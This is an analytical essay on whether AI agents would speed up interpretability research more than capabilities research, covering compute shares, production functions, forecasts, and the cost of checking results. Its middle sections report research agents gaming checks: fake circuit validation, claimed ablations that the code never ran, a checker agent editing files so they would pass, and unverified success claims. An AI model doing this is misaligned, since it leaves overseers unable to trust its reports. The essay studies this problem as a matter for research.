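A 100-billion-parameter model takes about 50 seconds on one H100 to read a 100,000-token transcript, so reading a million such transcripts takes 14,000 H100-hours, or perhaps twice that with attention included. A probe can check the same transcripts with very little extra compute if it uses activations that the agent's own model computes as it works. Interpretability could therefore reduce the amount of inference labs need for monitoring.

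### How a laboratory could reassign its chips

A laboratory can't quickly enlarge its stock of chips, but it can give more of them to a small field. Automation makes this easier because the laboratory can reassign labor along with the chips. A person may need years to become a good interpretability researcher, whereas a laboratory can switch an agent from capabilities work to interpretability by giving it new instructions. When agents do most of the research, the people who allocate chips also decide how much labor each field gets.

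Moving 1% of a lab's research compute to interpretability would be a large transfer for a small field. If a quarter of Anthropic's $10 billion compute bill for July through September 2026 went to research, 1% of research compute was worth $25 million, or about 8 million H100-hours. That would pay for almost two full SAE suites for the hypothetical frontier model, using sparse kernels. If interpretability currently received 1% of research compute, the transfer would double its supply. The extra compute would help only if the field had worthwhile experiments waiting and could judge the results.

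Plenty of research compute is available besides what companies use to train new products. Its other uses include running experiments at various scales, generating synthetic training data, and training models that are never released (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*).

The chips could also come from those that serve customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Taking compute from capability research delays new capabilities, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait longer for better models. Taking it from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive, but it reduces the service customers get now.

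In Gan's baseline, moving customers' compute to safety research early lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is smaller. Cutting capability research as well lowers the probability by at most one more percentage point. The sizes of these reductions depend on assumptions about how much safety researchers learn from extra compute, and the model does not treat interpretability separately.

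Such a transfer may not happen, because other users want the same chips. Customers pay for theirs, and capabilities researchers can promise better products. Other safety work also competes with interpretability. Constantin (2026) reports that new safety monitoring at OpenAI adds about 20% compute overhead, while EconoTimes puts all safety work at about 6% of Anthropic's research compute in one July week. The percentages have different bases, but they suggest that monitoring alone could absorb a large increase in safety compute.

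An earlier promise of compute is another reason for doubt. In July 2023 OpenAI promised its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, 20% of the compute the company had secured by then, for use over four years. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, and Jan Leike, one of its leaders, said on leaving that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute.

Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the team's share would have shrunk quickly because the 20% applied only to compute secured by mid-2023. You reports that OpenAI's compute spending has grown about threefold a year. If its stock of chips grew at the same rate, 20% of the 2023 stock would be less than 1% of the total three years later. A commitment to a small field would have to be a percentage of current compute to keep its value.

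Outsiders would also need a way to check such a commitment. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log the chip-hours used by every workload and publish the totals by purpose. In their example, capabilities research falls from 66% of compute to 20% when a company slows down. They argue that companies could manipulate a basic version, but that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points, an audit could confirm the fall from 66% to 20%, but it could miss a doubling of interpretability's share from 1% to 2%.

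## How to estimate the difference in speedup, and what else limits it

We can estimate the difference by giving each field its own production function. In this example, both fields get 100 times today's cognitive labor while their experiment compute stays the same. With r at −0.4, the value Erdil and Barnett borrowed from manufacturing, L^r is 100^(−0.4), or about 0.158, and the exponent 1/r is −2.5.

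For capabilities research with a compute share of 0.6, the new speed as a multiple of today's is

[0.6 + 0.4 × 0.158]^(−2.5) ≈ 2.8

For interpretability research on fixed models, with a compute share of 0.1, it is

[0.1 + 0.9 × 0.158]^(−2.5) ≈ 34

Interpretability research that relies heavily on training SAEs falls in between. With a compute share of 0.3, it becomes about 9 times as fast. The formula a^(1/r) gives speed ceilings of 3.6 for capabilities research, 20 for SAE-heavy interpretability and 316 for work on fixed models.

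### Where the compute shares come from

Company accounts give some support for the 0.6. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025 and $2.9 billion on everything other than compute, which makes research compute 59% of the two combined. MiniMax spent $142 million on research compute and $48 million on staff in the first nine months of 2025, a share of 75%. Zhipu AI's share was 72% in the first half of 2025. These figures include spending on employees who do no research, which lowers the share, but they also include final training runs, which raise it.

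The interpretability shares are assumptions, because nobody has published a budget for the field. At $3 per H100-hour and $100,000 per researcher per month, a share of 0.1 means each researcher uses about 3,700 H100-hours a month, and a share of 0.3 means about 14,300. The typical published project on a fixed model used about 200 H100-hours. That would imply a share of 0.006 and a speed 92 times today's. The higher share of 0.1 allows for the possibility that researchers would use more compute if they could get it, and for expensive work on fixed models, such as patching long agent transcripts.

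### Which parameter matters most

The table shows the speed with 100 times the labor for several values of r, with the ceiling in parentheses.

| r | Capabilities (share 0.6) | SAE-heavy interpretability (0.3) | Interpretability on fixed models (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.7 (1.7) | 3.3 (3.3) | 9.2 (10) |
| −0.4 | 2.8 (3.6) | 9.2 (20) | 34 (316) |
| −0.2 | 4.0 (13) | 15 (412) | 49 (100,000) |
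| 0 | 6.3 (none) | 25 (none) | 63 (none) |

If r is the same in both fields, its exact value hardly affects the comparison. Interpretability on fixed models speeds up 12 times as much as capabilities research at r = −0.4 and 10 times as much at r = 0. The compute share matters much more. At r = −0.4, raising interpretability's share from 0.1 to 0.3 cuts the ratio from 12 to 3.3. The share for capabilities research is also uncertain, and raising it from 0.45 to 0.75 lowers that field's speed from 4.7 to 1.8. Across all these shares, the ratio ranges from 2 to 19.

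The comparison becomes much less certain if r differs between the fields. Suppose capabilities researchers can easily switch to scaffolds and faster code (r = 0), while interpretability researchers have no good substitute for their experiments (r = −1). Interpretability on fixed models is still slightly ahead, at 9.2 against 6.3, but SAE-heavy interpretability falls behind at 3.3. The difference in r could also favor interpretability researchers, since they have many methods to choose from. Nobody has estimated r for either field separately, and even for AI research as a whole, Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from the same data.

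Interpretability's lead also depends on the amount of labor. With only ten times today's labor, which is Cotra's guess for Anthropic in late 2026, the speeds at r = −0.4 are 2.0 for capabilities research, 3.9 for SAE-heavy interpretability and 7.0 for work on fixed models, so the lead is a factor of two to three and a half. Giving interpretability more chips would increase the lead. Doubling its compute, which might take only 1% of a laboratory's research compute, raises the speed with 100 times the labor from 9.2 to 15 in the SAE-heavy case and from 34 to 45 on fixed models.

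All these speeds assume that a hundred agents working at once achieve as much as one agent working a hundred times as fast. In practice, the hundred agents may duplicate each other's work. Whitfill and Wu allow for this by raising research effort to a power λ, which is at most 1. They do not estimate λ. If it were 0.5, the three speeds at r = −0.4 would fall to 1.7, 3.0 and 5.9, and the lead on fixed models would shrink from a factor of 12 to 3.5.

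### A forecast with seven factors

The production function leaves out how well AI can do the work. Jan Wehner tried to include that in *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, a forum post about the order in which AI will make ten areas of AI research, five in safety and five in capabilities, ten times as fast. Wehner rated each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher numbers meaning that the factor favors automation, and took a weighted average. The table gives the ratings for interpretability and for research on pretraining algorithms. Its last row gives the averages recalculated without compute.

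| Factor | Weight | Interpretability | Pretraining research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 7.62 | 3.12 |
| Engineering more than insight | 1.5 | 4.56 | 6.12 |
| Data available to train AI on | 0.2 | 4.88 | 7.75 |
| Feedback quality | 2.5 | 3.88 | 7.50 |
| Freedom from compute limits | 2.5 | 7.88 | 2.12 |
| Low risk of sabotage by the AI | 0.4 | 2.00 | 9.00 |
| Companies' incentive to automate | 0.5 | 3.88 | 9.38 |
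| Weighted average | | 5.53 | 5.37 |
| Weighted average without compute | | 4.6 | 6.7 |

Interpretability ranks slightly ahead of pretraining research, but only because of compute. Without that factor, pretraining research leads by a wide margin. A small reduction in compute's weight, from 2.5 to below about 2.3, would also put pretraining research first.

The other capabilities areas score higher than interpretability even with compute included. Post-training and data generation each get 6.2, training efficiency 7.1 and agent scaffolding 7.3. Compute limits these areas less than it limits pretraining research, and their results are easier to check than interpretability results. Wehner's forecast therefore supports a much narrower claim than the two-field calculation does, namely that interpretability may overtake research on pretraining algorithms but not capabilities research in general.

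The numbers are rough. Wehner spent about a week on the forecast, which averages Wehner's own ratings, weighted at five-eighths, with those of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. Wehner warns that the conclusions are sensitive to the weights. The forecast also leaves out how easily agents can divide up the work and where people would slow it down.

In a weighted average, a good rating on one factor can also make up for a bad rating on another, whereas in the production function, compute can cap the speedup. At r = −0.4, pretraining research with a compute share of 0.6 can never become ten times as fast on today's chips. Interpretability on fixed models reaches that speedup with 16 times the labor, and SAE-heavy interpretability with 136 times. If compute sets a ceiling, Wehner's method understates interpretability's advantage. But the method also lets other factors make up for interpretability's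 low rating on feedback quality. If nobody can tell which results are right, short tasks and spare chips may not help much.

### Why interpretability results are hard to check

In an essay on automating safety research, Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. The easiest kind to evaluate has a number to improve. The second is "normal science", where experiments give evidence but no single score decides the answer. The hardest is conceptual research, where people can do little except think about whether an argument is right. Pretraining research is close to the first kind because the loss is a good score. Most interpretability research is normal science.

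Evaluation matters for automation because developers can train AI directly on a reliable score, and because they need a way to notice when an AI doing research has cheated or gone wrong. Carlsmith points out that people judge a colleague's work partly by what they know of the colleague. They often have good evidence that a human researcher was honestly trying to get the right answer. They have less evidence of this for an AI system, so they have to rely more on checking the work itself.

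The two fields also check their results differently. In the hypothetical pretraining project, the check was the confirming runs, which took 93% of the compute. A pretraining researcher with enough chips can get an answer by doing those runs. An interpretability researcher can rerun a probe for $3, but that only shows whether the accuracy was a fluke. Someone still has to decide whether the experiment supports the explanation.

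People disagree about how serious this problem is. *Which technical AI safety fields are going to be automated first?*, a forum post whose author calls it rough, gives interpretability 5 out of 5 for feedback quality because researchers can test a steering method by looking at the model's outputs. Treating that as a 10 on Wehner's scale would raise interpretability's total from 5.5 to 7.3, level with scaffolding. The disagreement is partly about what counts as interpretability. Researchers can easily measure whether a steering vector makes text more formal, but not whether a circuit explains how the model reached its answer. Even according to the post, new methods will probably need some human insight.

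### What happens when agents do the research

By late 2025, review had become the bottleneck in at least one research group. In the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan (2025) called mechanistic interpretability, the search for mechanisms inside models, a "dream problem" for research agents because the experiments need only a model and some compute. Off-the-shelf agents could already search for circuits when told to, but their results were hard to review and trust. One agent "validated" its circuit with code that only checked whether each component was on the list it had been given. Others reported removing parts of a model to test their effect, but their code didn't do this.

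Tan's group built an agent, MechEvalAgent, to do the checking. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 30 pieces of interpretability research: ten replications by agents, ten open-ended studies by agents and ten code repositories written by people. MechEvalAgent reads the plan, the code and the report, reruns the experiments, and tests whether the findings hold for new data or another model. It then fills in a checklist, which human experts also filled in for comparison.

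More than 90% of the projects failed at least one item on reproducibility, and 80% failed at least one on consistency between claims and evidence. Many of these failures were minor, such as a missing software package, so the figures do not mean that 90% of the conclusions were wrong. But some were serious. In one study, an agent wrote that its results "strongly supported" the hypothesis, although its circuit had retained −4.2% of the model's performance. Another agent calculated a key figure from only the first 20 examples without saying so, and got 0.66 instead of the 0.72 that the full data gives.

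MechEvalAgent caught 67 of the 87 failures that the experts found, plus 51 that they had missed. It usually took less than half an hour to check agents' work and about an hour to check people's, while the experts averaged 2.2 hours. When Bai and colleagues didn't let MechEvalAgent run the code, its agreement with the experts fell from above 80% to about 45%. So a good check has to repeat at least part of the experiment, which gives research with low compute costs another advantage. Repeating one of the confirming runs in the pretraining project would cost about $12,600.

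The test was small, and the human experts were three of the paper's authors, who each reviewed different projects. In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the files it was supposed to check so that they would pass. Better access controls largely fixed that, but Tan described a deeper problem in the talk, that the group did not know how to evaluate MechEvalAgent itself. The 20 failures it missed tended to require judgment about scope and interpretation, which is the hardest thing to put on a checklist.

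Evidence from other kinds of AI research is similar. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, describes an agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks, though none of the claims had passed verification. It also cites audits in which automated reviewers were too generous to AI-written papers and marked down statements that drew attention to risks. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), two agents each wrote a paper, had it reviewed by several AI tools, and gave too much weight to the most lenient review. Human experts rejected both papers, as had most of the AI reviews. But because neither paper was good, the study couldn't show whether the AI reviewers recognized quality or would have rejected any paper.

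In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) describe the same bottleneck outside AI research. They told groups of coding agents to make progress in optimization theory and several physical sciences, and within weeks had more results than they could review in months. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, and a computer had verified some of the proofs, but interpretability has no equivalent of a proof checker. The paper also cites a survey of 637 scientists in the US and UK. Of those who saved time by using AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. Checking therefore used up only part of the gain for most of them.

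### How slow checking caps the gain

Suppose that checking takes a fraction c of the time needed for a study today. Automation makes everything else s times as fast, but people go on checking at the same pace. The study as a whole then becomes

1 / (c + (1 − c)/s)

times as fast. However large s is, this can't exceed 1/c.

c depends on the size of the study. The 2.2 hours that Bai and colleagues' experts needed is 1.4% of a study that takes one person a month (160 working hours), but 28% of one that takes an eight-hour day. The table applies the formula to the speeds from the first calculation, 34 for work on fixed models and 9.2 for SAE-heavy work.

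| Share of time spent on checking today | Fixed models | SAE-heavy | Cap from checking alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 9.2 | none |
| 1.4% (a month-long study) | 24 | 8.3 | 73 |
| 10% | 7.9 | 5.1 | 10 |
| 28% (a one-day study) | 3.4 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2 |

If capabilities research needs no human checking and becomes 2.8 times as fast, SAE-heavy interpretability loses its lead when checking takes 28% of the time, and work on fixed models loses its lead at 34%. In practice, capabilities research needs some checking too, so the true thresholds are a little higher.

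A quick review of a large study therefore does not severely limit the speedup. Checking becomes a severe limit when agents produce many small results, or when a result needs far more scrutiny than a checklist provides. Braun's experience with parameter decomposition may be an example, since his estimate of the speedup fell by more than half when the runs became longer and the results became harder to judge.

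Hiring more reviewers raises the cap, but it is expensive. If 100 agents each finish one study a day, checking the studies takes 220 hours a day, which requires about 28 full-time reviewers. At $150 an hour, the rate Chen and colleagues paid human researchers, one check costs $330, compared with about $9 for the probe experiment, including the agent's inference. The same check would add about 1% to the cost of a $27,300 pretraining test.

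Running more experiments also produces more false leads. Suppose agents test 1,000 ideas, of which 10 are right, with a test that passes 80% of the right ideas and 5% of the wrong ones. About 58 ideas pass, and only 8 of them are right. Reviewing all 58 takes about 127 hours, or 16 hours for each right idea.

Low-cost experiments can remove many of these false leads. If the agents first repeat the test on new data for the 58 ideas that passed, about 9 pass again, and 6 or 7 of those are right. The repeats cost around $540 in total and cut the reviewing to about 3 hours per real finding. Repeating the test removes only false positives that are due to chance. If the code is wrong, or the experiment measures something other than what the agent thinks, repeating it gives the same wrong answer. Many of the failures in Bai and colleagues' sample were of this kind.

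### Scoring methods by whether they are useful

Another way to reduce human checking is to give interpretability a score that is hard to cheat. Jacob Pfau proposes one in *Prospects for Alignment Automation*. The idea is to judge an interpretability method by how much it helps another AI system answer questions about a model's behavior, instead of judging the explanations it produces. The procedure has four steps:

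1. A research agent develops a method using one set of tasks.
2. The method analyzes the model once, without seeing the tasks that will be used for scoring. This step is comparable to training an SAE.
3. A second agent attempts the held-out tasks twice, once with the results of the analysis and once without.
4. The method's score goes up if the second agent gives better answers or uses fewer FLOP with the analysis than without it.

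The tasks should take a lot of compute to solve by observing the model's behavior, but their answers should be easy to verify. Pfau's examples include predicting which of many training examples would improve the model most, and estimating how well the model could do on a task with the best possible prompt. Keeping the scoring tasks hidden prevents the research agent from building a separate probe for each one. Pfau expects about 25 tasks to be enough. He rules out using a language model as the judge because the research agent would learn to exploit its biases.

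Researchers first have to find the right answers by brute force. For the training-example task on a 9-billion-parameter model, they could update the model on each of 1,000 examples and measure its loss on 100,000 tokens each time, which takes about 1.3 H100-hours. If each of the 25 tasks took a hundred times as much, the total would be about 3,200 H100-hours, but the work would be done only once. Spread over 1,000 candidate methods, it comes to about 3 H100-hours each. The tasks eventually become unreliable as tests, because after enough attempts some method will score well by luck.

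Each new method also adds analysis and inference costs. If the analysis takes as much compute as one Gemma Scope SAE, it costs about $96. If the second agent spends an hour on each of eight held-out tasks with the analysis and another hour on each without it, its inference adds $64 at $4 an hour. Scoring a method would then cost $160, so a laboratory could score about 170 methods for the price of testing one pretraining idea.

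The advantage disappears on a frontier model. An analysis that takes as much compute as the 16-million-feature SAE needs about 15,000 H100-hours even with sparse kernels, which costs $45,000 per method. Pfau's FLOP penalty does not cover this analysis, so the research agent would not improve its score by using less compute on it. Laboratories would probably develop methods on small models and confirm the best ones on large models, much as they do in pretraining research. Interpretability researchers would have a better score to optimize, but their share of compute would rise.

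A high score would also not guarantee that people understand the model better. A commenter noted that the procedure doesn't require the analysis to be readable, and Pfau agreed that the result might not be interpretability in the current sense. Pfau estimates a 35% chance that the approach would find general structures that predict much of a model's behavior, a 25% chance that it would produce a collection of specialized tools that give human researchers little insight, and a 5% chance that it would explain the model completely.

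Some of the most important safety questions don't fit the procedure. Finding situations where a model would behave badly requires recognizing bad behavior, which at scale requires the kind of AI judge Pfau rules out. Pfau also doubts that the method would reveal a model's long-term plans if the tasks used to develop it involved only short texts.
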